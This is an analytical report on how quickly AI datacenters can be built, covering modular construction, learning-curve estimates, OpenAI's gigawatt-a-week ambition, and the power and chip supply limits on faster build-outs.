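Modular building cuts costs by just under 8%, or $1.1 million per megawatt. Builders save about $0.6 million on construction services and $0.5 million on installation, while switchgear and transformers cost the same wherever workers install them. Factory wages are barely lower, at $33 an hour against $34 on site, but overtime and site premiums raise the effective cost of a field electrician to about $63. Modular building also adds the module maker's profit margin on top of the site contractor's, and the cost of a frame, bracing and transport for each unit. In Schneider's own analysis, module hardware costs about 40% more than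 conventional hardware, but savings on design and labour bring the total cost to 13% below that of a conventional build.

The construction saving is only about 3% of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for a complete datacenter with its servers. If the owner would otherwise have chips losing $500,000 in value per megawatt each month, finishing eight months early is worth $4 million per megawatt, nearly four times the construction saving. A landlord who doesn't own the chips gains about $1.5 million per megawatt in rent. Neither gains anything from finishing early if power or chips arrive after the building is ready.

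### Why vendors' numbers are bigger

| Product | Advertised cut in time | What the clock covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DSX POD | About 92% (six months to 14 days) | Deployment at a site that is already prepared |
| Vertiv SmartRun | Up to 85% | Overhead power bars and the enclosures that contain hot air |
| Schneider modules | 60% | Power and cooling modules |
| Vertiv MegaMod | Up to 50% | Deploying the module, compared with building it on site |
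| Flex power systems | 30% or more | Whole projects |

The percentage of time saved gets smaller when it is measured over more of the project. Suppose crews need six weeks to hang the power bars and enclosures, and a new product cuts that by 85%. That saves about five weeks, or roughly 5% of a 22-month build, but the build gets no shorter if another task on the critical path takes just as long. Flex's figure is the closest match to SemiAnalysis's because it covers roughly the same thing.

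Nvidia says its AI factory could be deployed in as little as 14 days (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia's AI factory to slash deployment time*), but that figure is for prepared sites (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days*). Groundworks alone take four to six months at a conventional hall, and building the pod in a factory also takes time. The 14 days could still be accurate for an owner with land, foundations and power ready, and Nvidia's design might suit a campus that adds pods for years.

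Fluidstack, a start-up building datacenters for Anthropic, aims to speed up much more of the job. It hopes to cut construction from several years to six months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). ServerNews' *400 МВт за полгода* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company presented Blackbird, a modular design that it says can deliver up to 400 MW in six months. The modules are about 10.5 MW each and are made in a factory in Glendale, Arizona, so a 400 MW site would need about 38 of them. But Fluidstack's website lists 250 MW in six months "from breaking ground" among the challenges the company is still working on. If it succeeds, it will build a site several times the size of a fully modular 50 MW hall in at least six months less than SemiAnalysis estimates for that hall.

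### What has to happen on site

After the groundworks, crews still have to lift each module into place, connect it to the power supply and cooling loops, and test it. A factory can complete only one of the five main levels of testing that SemiAnalysis describes, which checks that a unit works on its own. The other four have to happen on site.

SemiAnalysis puts commissioning at 3 to 8 months, with a midpoint of about 4.5 for a single hall. If commissioning still takes 4.5 months after the rest of the build has moved into factories, its share of the construction schedule grows from a fifth to about a third. Operators told Bontigui and colleagues that commissioning is the biggest gap in the modular process.

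Builders can shorten commissioning without skipping tests. They can test the first modules while later ones are still arriving, so only the final test of everything together has to wait until they have all arrived. They can use the site's own batteries as a test load instead of trucking in rented equipment. Some operators also check wiring and controls at the factory, then repeat part of the work on site in case shipping loosened something.

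### Trucks and factory queues

A loaded truck can use American highways without a special permit if it is no more than 102 inches (2.6 metres) wide and weighs no more than 80,000 pounds, which leaves about 24 US tons for the module. Schneider's 500-kilowatt power room weighs 25 tons, slightly more than that, and a 50 MW hall needs at least 100 rooms of that capacity.

Permits for larger loads cost only $15 to $100 per state, but loads wider than about 16 feet usually need an engineer to check the bridges on the route, which takes 7 to 21 days in each state. If four states do these reviews one after another, they take one to three months in total. The rules vary by state, so a module that needs no bridge review in Virginia may need one in Ohio.

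Modules can also break during shipping. Road vibration can put more stress on a module than normal operation does, so Aligned, another datacenter developer, sent a 3 MW unit fitted with sensors from Utah to Omaha and back. One truck carrying a large battery-backup module tipped over in West Virginia. Insurers may allow only one or two AI racks per truck because each is so valuable, which could be a problem for designs like Nvidia's that ship with the racks installed.

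Some builders have moved production closer to the site. Schneider, for example, has a factory beside Compass's campus in Red Oak, Texas. A factory next to a large campus avoids most of the transport problem, but it needs enough orders from that campus to stay busy.

Buyers also have to wait for the modules to be made. Vertiv's modular products have lead times of more than 12 months, and large manufacturers favour big orders. Suppose a company orders when it breaks ground, the modules arrive in month 12, and crews need seven months to connect and test them. The hall opens in month 19, which is within the 18 to 24 months that conventional construction takes. To save time, the company has to order during permitting, before it knows whether it will be allowed to build.

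Early orders also commit the buyer to a design. Engineers have to size the whole electrical system before a factory can build one power room, and a custom change can add about eight weeks. Since Nvidia's racks change every year or two, a module ordered early may not suit the chips that eventually go into it. Vinson described Nvidia's solution as building blocks of about 5 MW with enough spare capacity for two later generations of chips.

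### Is the equipment reliable, and is the estimate?

Factory work should be more consistent than work on site. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 95% of inspection points on modules are supposed to pass the first time, compared with 60 to 70% on site. But datacenter operators and electrical and mechanical contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had proven reliability problems and hadn't lived up to the vendors' claims. When a module fails, a repair crew has to come to the site, which can use up the time the module saved and put the servers at risk. Bontigui and colleagues give no failure rates, and the contractors aren't neutral because they compete with module factories for work. But some of the complaints come from the operators, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate.

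The 36% figure also needs an independent check, because SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies and thanks Schneider, QTS and Aligned for their help with the article. But its estimate is well below most vendors' claims, which makes it more believable.

McKinsey, which sells advice to the industry, estimates that better design and construction could save 10 to 20% of both time and cost. This neither confirms nor contradicts SemiAnalysis's figure, because McKinsey measures time only from the request for services to the start of construction, and its savings come from a set of changes that includes scheduling software and new contracts.

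The Terner Center estimates that building homes in factories can shorten construction by 20 to 50% under the right conditions. SemiAnalysis's 36% falls within that range, but housing is a more distant comparison because homes need far less electrical work and testing than datacenters.

None of these estimates comes from comparing finished modular datacenters with similar conventional ones. Build times from individual sites can't replace that comparison, because the fastest builders also had more money and workers than most. xAI had its first cluster at Colossus 2 running less than eight months after it began clearing land, which is faster than SemiAnalysis expects even for a complete datacenter delivered in blocks.

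## How far could repetition shorten a datacenter build?

SemiAnalysis estimates that moving as much work as possible into factories would cut construction of a 50 MW hall from about 22 months to 14. A builder can make that move only once, so later gains have to come from crews and factories repeating the same work. Repetition could plausibly save another two or three months by 2030, but it won't get a hall built on bare land in three months, because much of the remaining time goes to groundworks and testing.

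### A worked example

Learning rates from other industries mostly describe cost rather than build time, so the calculation below is this report's own illustration. It uses the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's stage lengths for a conventional build: 5 months of groundworks, 3.5 of shell, 9 of fit-out and 4.5 of commissioning. The stages run one after another and take 22 months, excluding permitting.

Suppose practice shortens the shell and fit-out by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, but doesn't affect groundworks or commissioning. After n doublings, construction takes

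T(n) = 9.5 + 12.5 × 0.8^n

months, where 9.5 is the length of the two fixed stages and 12.5 the length of the two that improve. After five doublings the 12.5 months have shrunk to 4.1, and the hall takes 13.6 months. No amount of further repetition gets it below 9.5.

| Doublings of output | 10% learning rate | 20% learning rate | 30% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 months | 22.0 months | 22.0 months |
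| 1 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 16.9 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| 5, if all four stages learn | 13.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Build time depends more on which stages improve than on how fast they improve. Raising the learning rate from 10% to 30% cuts the build time after five doublings by 5.3 months. Keeping the rate at 20% but letting groundworks and commissioning improve too cuts it by 6.4 months.

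Learning rates vary widely. With each doubling of cumulative output, the time wartime ships spent on the slipway fell by about 38% and solar panel prices fell by about 26%, while the labour needed to build a house hardly fell at all.

If the 9.5-month limit is wrong, commissioning is the most likely reason. Much of it is repetitive checking of wiring and controls, so crews and software should get faster at it. If commissioning time also fell by 20% with each doubling, the build would take 10.6 months after five doublings, and the limit would fall to 5 months, the time needed for groundworks.

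The limit also applies only to time saved through repetition. Builders can build faster than it allows, as xAI did at Colossus 2, by overlapping stages, adding crews or starting beside an existing building, none of which requires experience with the design.

### Moving work indoors is a one-time gain

The move into factories can easily look like learning in data on build times alone. Suppose a company's builds fall from 22 months to 14 while its cumulative output doubles twice. The fitted learning rate is 20% per doubling, and three more doublings at that rate would bring the build to 7.2 months. But if the whole fall came from moving work into factories, that gain can't be repeated, and builds could still take 14 months after three more doublings.

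Multiplying the two savings together is also a mistake. Going modular cuts the schedule by 36%, and five doublings at a 20% learning rate cut it by 38%. Together these would give a schedule of 8.7 months, which is less than the two fixed stages take. Both savings come out of the same 12.5 months of shell and fit-out, so the second can only shorten the time left after the first.

A better estimate starts from the 14-month modular build. If groundworks and commissioning still take 9.5 months, 4.5 months remain for assembly on site. If assembly time falls 20% with each doubling, it drops to 2.3 months after three doublings and 1.5 after five, which shortens the whole build to 11.8 and 11 months respectively. Moving work indoors therefore saves eight months, while five doublings of practice afterwards save another three.

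Practice inside the module factory would shorten the wait for delivery if the factory used its extra speed to work through its backlog of orders. It doesn't directly shorten the construction schedule, because the factory builds modules while work proceeds on site.

### How many doublings are available by 2030?

Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, but demand for power rooms and cooling units grows more slowly, because builders buy them by the megawatt and each generation of chips does more computing per watt. If sales keep growing at that rate and compute per watt keeps rising 40% a year, as it has at the record sites, the power that new chips need will grow about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. That allows 3.4 doublings between now and the end of 2030. If modules' share of all capacity also grows by half by then, modular output will go through 4.0 doublings.

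Counting only projects already announced gives a somewhat lower number of doublings. SemiAnalysis tracks 61 GW at sites that use prefabrication or modules. Many of these sites are probably unfinished, since Epoch AI counts only 20.4 GW in operation at 99 large AI sites. If between an eighth and a quarter of the 61 GW is running today, finishing the rest would take two to three doublings. Developers will presumably announce more projects that open before 2030.

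Individual customers plan to grow about as fast. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that an OpenAI memo put the company's capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, with 30 GW planned by 2030. Going from 1.9 to 30 GW takes about four doublings, and part of that growth has happened in 2026.

A single campus can also provide several doublings if the builder sticks to one design. According to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing a site for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, with 17 planned buildings and 8,024 MW of contracted capacity. Going from one building to 17 would be just over four doublings. But the phases run from 2028 to 2032, so the crews will have only part of that practice by 2030.

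Three or four doublings by 2030 therefore look plausible, while five would need faster growth than the recent trend or a quick switch to modules. At a 20% learning rate, a conventional build would take about 16 months after three doublings and 14.5 after four. A modular build would take a little under 12 months after three or four doublings.

New suppliers can report far more doublings than this. If Fluidstack fills one 400 MW site with its 10.5 MW modules, its cumulative output will double more than five times between the first module and the 38th. That would be real progress, but it would start from a first module that probably takes longer to build and install than an experienced supplier's. The counts above start from the industry's existing output because the 22- and 14-month figures already reflect the experience gained from it.

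### What resets the curve

These counts assume that a hall built in 2030 benefits from everything builders learned on today's halls. Nvidia changes its racks every year or two, and evidence from aircraft production suggests that only some experience carries over from one generation to the next.

Changing the design can cancel much of the progress. Suppose the design changes every two years and cumulative output doubles 1.7 times between changes. If half of the experience still applies to the new design, the builder loses one doubling at each change, for a net gain of 0.7 per generation. With two changes by the end of 2030, the builder has gained 1.4 doublings instead of 3.4, and a modular build takes 12.8 months instead of 11.6. If only a quarter of the experience carries over, the builder loses two doublings at each change, which is more than it gained since the last one.

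How much experience carries over from one datacenter build to the next depends on which parts of the design change. Crews pour much the same foundations for any chip. The electrical system is changing more, because the industry is moving from alternating current at 415 or 480 volts to direct current at 800 volts. Higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and therefore less copper, which matters as racks draw more power. Bontigui and colleagues describe the older electrical designs as well templated. Only a handful of reference designs exist for 800 volts, and none are mature, so engineers still work out each facility's layout separately.

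Some of the new equipment also replaces what workers have learned to assemble. DG Matrix, for example, sells a power-electronics unit that replaces part of the usual chain of transformers, switchgear and batteries. A factory that has become quick at wiring switchgear would have less use for that skill.

Denser racks also change the cooling. Aligned's air-cooling system handles up to about 50 kilowatts per rack, and its liquid-cooling system handles more than 350. Aligned keeps the main chilled-water loop and its connections the same for both, so that a hall can switch between them without a complete redesign. If that works, the experience gained from building the loop will still apply when the chips change, even if the experience gained from fitting out the racks doesn't.

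Software could also shorten resets. The electrical design for a facility normally takes several engineers more than two months. Aran Industries, a start-up, is building tools that it hopes will reduce this to hours of computing plus one engineer's review. Faster design would help builders start on each new generation sooner, though crews would still have to learn to install it.

Having many incompatible designs also slows learning. Bontigui and colleagues count more than 80 companies in the modular market and find that datacenter operators aren't converging on one approach. QTS, for example, is moving to repeatable 60 MW blocks, which have little in common with Meta's fabric halls or AWS's skids. If eight designs share the market equally and no experience carries over between them, each has had three fewer doublings of cumulative production than a single common design would have had. At a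 20% learning rate, the tasks that improve with practice then take almost twice as long as they would with the common design.

A single customer can add to the variety by using chips from different makers. The Pike County site will use only Nvidia hardware, but OpenAI has also designed its own chip. In November 2026 it agreed to rent 457 MW of AMD capacity for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). Cooling and power layouts that suit one maker's racks may not suit another's.

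Existing buildings reduce the effect of new chips because they can be refitted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the Ohio site as one that OpenAI can upgrade with each generation of chips (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A refit skips the groundworks and shell, so it could be much quicker than a new build. But it replaces capacity on land that already has a power connection, so a company that wants many more gigawatts still has to build on new land.

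### OpenAI's gigawatt a week

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He expected this to take years and to need new ideas in chips, power, construction and robotics.

A month later, Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI had committed to about 30 GW for $1.4 trillion, and that it would eventually like to add a gigawatt a week. He said "we're not committed to this yet" about the weekly goal, as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. Each gigawatt then cost more than $40 billion, according to techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. Altman hoped to get that down to about $20 billion. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost roughly $1 trillion a year, the figure in Slashdot's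 *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025).

The closest thing to a datacenter factory is in Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank bought a former car plant. Parameter's *SoftBank Invests $3 Billion in Ohio Factory to Build OpenAI Data Centers* reports that SoftBank planned to spend up to $3 billion converting the plant to make modular datacenters for sites including Milam County, Texas. Production was due to start in early 2026.

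OpenAI said in September 2025 that Lordstown, which will have its own datacenter, and Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* projects 214 MW of IT power at Lordstown in early 2027. Its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects the full 857 MW at Milam County only at the end of 2028, more than three years after land clearing began. Epoch deliberately chose a cautious date, since sites so far have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to a gigawatt. Neither site had any computing capacity running in the summer of 2026, and the promised factory has not yet visibly changed the schedule.

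Most of OpenAI's progress since then has been in signing contracts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had passed its 2029 goal of securing 10 GW in the United States and had added more than 3 GW in 90 days. That is just under a quarter of a gigawatt a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that these are contracts, including 2 GW from Amazon, and that OpenAI had turned down an expansion in Texas, paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway.

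By June, Hsiao's *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (2026) was describing OpenAI's pivot from building compute to renting it. In July, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure". She said the company would own, partner or buy, depending on what made economic sense, and match capacity to credible demand.

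The Ohio lease followed in August. OpenAI (2026) said it covers about 8 GW of IT power, with the first 800 MW due in 2028 and construction lasting until 2032. SB Energy will build and own the site, and OpenAI will pay only as capacity becomes available. At a gigawatt a week, the whole campus would take eight weeks' output, compared with six years on the current plan.

OpenAI is still building datacenters. A $30 billion site in Georgia is the first that it designed and led itself, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*). In October it put its datacenter work under Uday Ruddarraju, who previously ran infrastructure at xAI. Altman still talks about a much larger build-out, and Constantin (2026, *Sam Altman*) reports that he that month called datacenters that replicate themselves with robots' help "within grasp". But he expected robots to end the shortage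 of compute only "over a long period of time".

The company's own targets are well short of the gigawatt a week that Altman described. Growing from 1.9 GW in 2025 to 30 GW in 2030 means adding about 5.6 GW a year on average, roughly a tenth of the 52 GW a year that his rate implies.

### What a shorter build would change

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the amount of construction that a gigawatt a week would require at any one time:

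work in progress = throughput × lead time

The law holds for averages when construction runs at a steady pace. A builder that finishes 1 GW a week has 52 GW under construction if each gigawatt takes 12 months, and 13 GW if each takes three months. The table also includes the conventional and fully modular schedules and uses Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Construction time | Under construction at once | 50 MW halls under construction | Annual spending |
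|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 95 GW | 1,900 | $2.0 trillion |
| 14 months | 61 GW | 1,200 | $2.0 trillion |
| 12 months | 52 GW | 1,040 | $2.0 trillion |
| 3 months | 13 GW | 260 | $2.0 trillion |

Even on the fully modular schedule, one company would need as much capacity under construction as SemiAnalysis tracks at all modular and prefabricated sites combined.

Shorter builds reduce the money tied up in unfinished halls but not annual spending, because the builder still pays for 52 GW a year. If the $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and equipment is spent evenly over construction, the builder has spent an average of $6 billion on each unfinished gigawatt. At any time, 12-month builds then tie up about $310 billion, and three-month builds about $80 billion.

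Doing the same work on each hall in three months instead of twelve wouldn't change the number of workers needed either. Conventional fit-out takes about 12,000 hours of field work per megawatt, so completing a gigawatt a week takes 12 million hours a week, or 300,000 people working 40 hours each. Moving work into factories cuts field labour to 4,500 hours per megawatt, or about 110,000 people, plus those in the factories.

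The 13 GW figure also leaves out the work before the three months begin. Permitting takes about 12.5 months and groundworks another 5, and building the hall faster shortens neither. At a gigawatt a week, another 76 GW of sites would be in those stages. A builder that wants to finish halls in three months therefore has to commit to land and start permitting well over a year ahead, for many more sites than it has halls going up.

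## Could power supply keep up with faster construction?

The US grid probably couldn't keep up with faster construction. A large datacenter may wait seven years or more for a connection, several times as long as it takes to build. Companies that generate electricity on site can start much sooner, but they need permits, a gas supply and equipment that often takes years to arrive. Cutting construction time from 22 months to 14 helps only if the power is ready by then.

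### How long power takes to arrive

Turbine makers described the waits for their turbines to investors in summer 2026, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). The other figures are SemiAnalysis estimates, mostly from *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) and *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026).

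| What the site needs | Wait in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas | Too little spare generation, slow studies, scarce equipment |
| Large gas turbine | About 3 years (Siemens Energy); delivery in 2031 (GE Vernova) | Full factories |
| Large transformer | 3–4 years | Full factories and a scarce component |
| Switchgear | 12–18 months | Full factories |

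Large turbines and transformers used to take about 18 months to arrive. One part of the mechanism that adjusts a transformer's voltage now takes three to five years, and the transformer can't ship without it. Switchgear and the smaller transformers inside a datacenter arrive sooner.

A grid connection takes longest because it needs spare generating capacity as well as this equipment. The utility first studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the new site, then orders transformers and breakers. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

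In one forecast, the United States adds about 15 GW a year of firm capacity, which grid operators can count on when demand peaks, rising to more than 20 GW a year by 2030. In the same forecast, new datacenters need 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. PJM, the largest US grid operator, has already fallen about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target for 2027–28.

New gas plants won't close the gap quickly, because they now take at least four years to develop, up from about two. Skilled labour is also short. The country has only about 10,200 boilermakers, who fit the high-pressure parts of the most efficient gas plants.

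Speculative requests make the queues look worse than they are. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues think about 311 GW of that will never materialise. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began requiring a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls the land.

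### Why turbine makers expand slowly

GE Vernova's orders and reservations reached 116 GW in mid-2026. In one quarter it signed 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. It plans to raise its manufacturing capacity from 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030, but an analyst quoted by Jaffe said the expansion depends on firm future orders. Even if the expansion goes ahead, capacity would grow about 11% a year, while the power that new AI chips need is growing about 1.8-fold a year.

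Siemens Energy has a 69 GW backlog and expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year. It has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add 15 more. Mitsubishi aims to double its capacity from the 2024 level, though its finance chief said it wouldn't immediately seek twice as many orders.

Turbine makers have reasons to be cautious about expanding. A factory expansion can take two to three years, and a plant built for a boom may open after it ends, as solar manufacturers discovered. Some orders are also speculative. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. But Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

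Transformer makers face the same delay. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

Turbines and transformers come from factories, so Wright's law could lower their costs, but their cumulative output doubles slowly. A company that has made 15 GW of turbines a year for 30 years would need another 15 years to double its cumulative output, even if it doubled production to 30 GW a year. Any savings would also take time to reach buyers while demand exceeds supply. One buyer who took over someone else's delivery slot paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

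Gas engines have better prospects. They are much smaller, and smaller products tend to have somewhat higher learning rates. Their makers are also expanding faster. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030, an increase of about 23% a year. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Utilities buy few of these engines, so datacenter companies face less competition for them.

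### Generating power on site

Engineers call on-site generation "behind the meter" because it is on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site generation to power about 3 GW of US datacenter IT capacity by the end of 2026. They count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for AI sites, so most of the planned capacity is still unproven.

A power plant for an off-grid datacenter costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about 13% of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for the datacenter and its servers. Idle chips lose about $500 million in value per gigawatt each month, so the plant is worth its price if it lets them start ten months sooner. This comparison leaves out fuel costs, but also the revenue the chips would earn.

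US gas turbine plants that could emit more than 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year usually need a federal review that can add years to a project. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a plant reaches that threshold at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant would emit nearly four times the threshold.

xAI avoided the wait at Colossus 2 by putting the power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. An affiliate bought the site in July 2025, and the first cluster was running about three months later. Mississippi let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

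**Gas engines.** OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has a planned IT capacity of 1.4 GW and uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start operating imminently.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less nitrogen oxide. Texas regulators authorised a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks for a $900 fee, although it may never be built. Projects can still face local opposition. For example, the city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for a 73 MW fuel-cell installation at an AWS datacenter.

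Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how several delays can combine. In November 2025 the developer applied to run gas turbines in two plants, each just under the 250-ton limit. The applications drew about 7,155 public comments. The developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, but in August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit process. The campus also needs a gas pipeline, which had no approved route when it missed its contractual date of 15 August.

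At the first Colossus site, the chips' power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wore out the turbines. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load, which helps the generators run safely but doesn't replace them.

**Solar.** Solar farms don't need a gas pipeline or an air permit for burning fuel, but an off-grid site has to store enough power for the night. The electronics that connect solar panels and batteries also supply too little current in a short circuit for ordinary breakers to trip reliably. Crusoe is trying solar with Redwood batteries, while Google's large solar and battery projects remain connected to the grid.

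A datacenter can sometimes connect to the grid sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand is highest. Epoch AI describes arrangements that cut a site's power use for 1 to 5% of the year. Even if a site shut down completely for 5% of the year, its idle chips would lose about $300,000 in value per megawatt, less than they would lose in one month of waiting to connect.

Texas rules that took effect in July 2026 let a site connect at full size if ERCOT can reduce its power use when lines are congested. In May, regulators approved a 760 MW datacenter next to an existing 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. ERCOT says the two datacenter-plant pairings approved by then require the datacenters to cut their use or switch to backup, so the plants can return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes. Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible use could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect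 commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption.

### Were half of 2026's datacenters delayed?

In early 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30 to 50% of the datacenter capacity due worldwide that year wouldn't open on time. It counted at least 16 GW in about 140 projects. Only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects hadn't said how they would get power, according to Latitude Media. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline also found that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 had been late.

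The claim grew as others repeated it. TechSpot, for example, applied the estimate to the United States and described the projects as "delayed or canceled".

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline had counted announcements that were never realistic. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. They also said the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their own 2026 forecasts for North America had changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites.

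The two sides agree that many announced projects won't open on time. They disagree mainly about whether those projects should be counted. SemiAnalysis has the better argument on this point, because a delay to a project with no land, permits or equipment is weak evidence of how long a serious builder has to wait.

But SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts it is defending, and an unchanged forecast can still be wrong. In June it expected Oracle's New Mexico campus to get its first power in 2029, but by September it expected gas in spring 2027 and full power in mid-2028.

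Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe delays at a New Jersey project, where a developer building for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish its first 50 MW in four months, using extensive prefabrication. The shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and slow installation stretched the job to 10 or 11 months. That is still faster than SemiAnalysis's 14-month estimate for a fully modular hall.

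As of early December 2026, it is too soon for a complete count of the sites that opened this year. Epoch AI's late-November total of 20.4 GW includes sites that opened in earlier years. Progress varies widely between sites. Colossus 2 more than doubled its IT power between April and late November, while OpenAI's Lordstown and Milam County sites were still not running in the summer.

Companies' own figures for added capacity are hard to check. Microsoft said it had added about a gigawatt in each of two consecutive quarters. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, estimated in May that Microsoft's two best-known AI sites had only about 342 MW between them. The estimate doesn't disprove Microsoft's claim, because the newsletter couldn't account for capacity that Microsoft rents or hasn't publicised. Microsoft didn't answer the newsletter's question about whether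 the added capacity was already in use.

### The United States and China

China has more room for datacenters on its grid than the US. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW, the upper end of its estimate for US AI datacenters in late 2027, is about 5% of US generation but 2.5% of China's. It would be about 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, so those countries would struggle to host that much capacity.

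China also adds power much faster than the United States. According to official statistics, it added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50 GW of large-scale capacity. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which grid operators can't fully count on at peak times, so its lead in firm power is smaller than those totals imply.

Chinese factories are also easing the US shortage of electrical equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that US datacenter companies increasingly buy Chinese equipment, sometimes through American brokers, and that xAI probably uses Chinese transformers or breakers. New trade restrictions could lengthen the wait for power in the US even if American factories expand on schedule.

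## Could chip supply and finance keep up with faster construction?

Chip supply probably couldn't keep up with much faster construction for long. In late 2026 the leading chipmaker had no spare output, and expanding a chip factory takes about two years, while SemiAnalysis estimates that a modular datacenter hall takes 14 months. Finance has limited growth less so far, although three of the four biggest cloud companies now spend more cash than their businesses generate. Where finished chips are waiting for a building, faster construction would provide a one-time gain by putting them to work sooner.

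### How AI chips are made

An AI chip is made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the wafers for advanced AI chips in factories called fabs. It prints the circuits with lithography machines, which come mostly from the Dutch company ASML. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly. TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS.

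| Stage | Supply in 2026 | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Up to 175,000 a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, still too few | About 2 years to upgrade a fab, 4–5 years to build one |
| Chipmaking tools | Too few to meet demand from fabs | 12–18 months for delivery |
| Packaging | About 130,000 wafers a month by the end of the year | Due to double by 2028; equipment takes up to 8 months to arrive |
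| Memory | Three main suppliers, in shortage | Probably about 2 years |

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimated the times for fabs and tools in a September 2025 article for Epoch AI. The wafer output comes from Sohail (2026), *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, the packaging capacity from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and the wait for packaging equipment from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The memory estimate is an inference. Memory makers also have to build and equip fabs, so they probably need about as long as TSMC to expand.

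The stage of chip production that most limits supply has changed over time. In 2025, packaging and high-bandwidth memory held back output more than processors did, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, TSMC's two newest processes and its packaging were all in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In December, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers that the company had no extra wafers and blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*).

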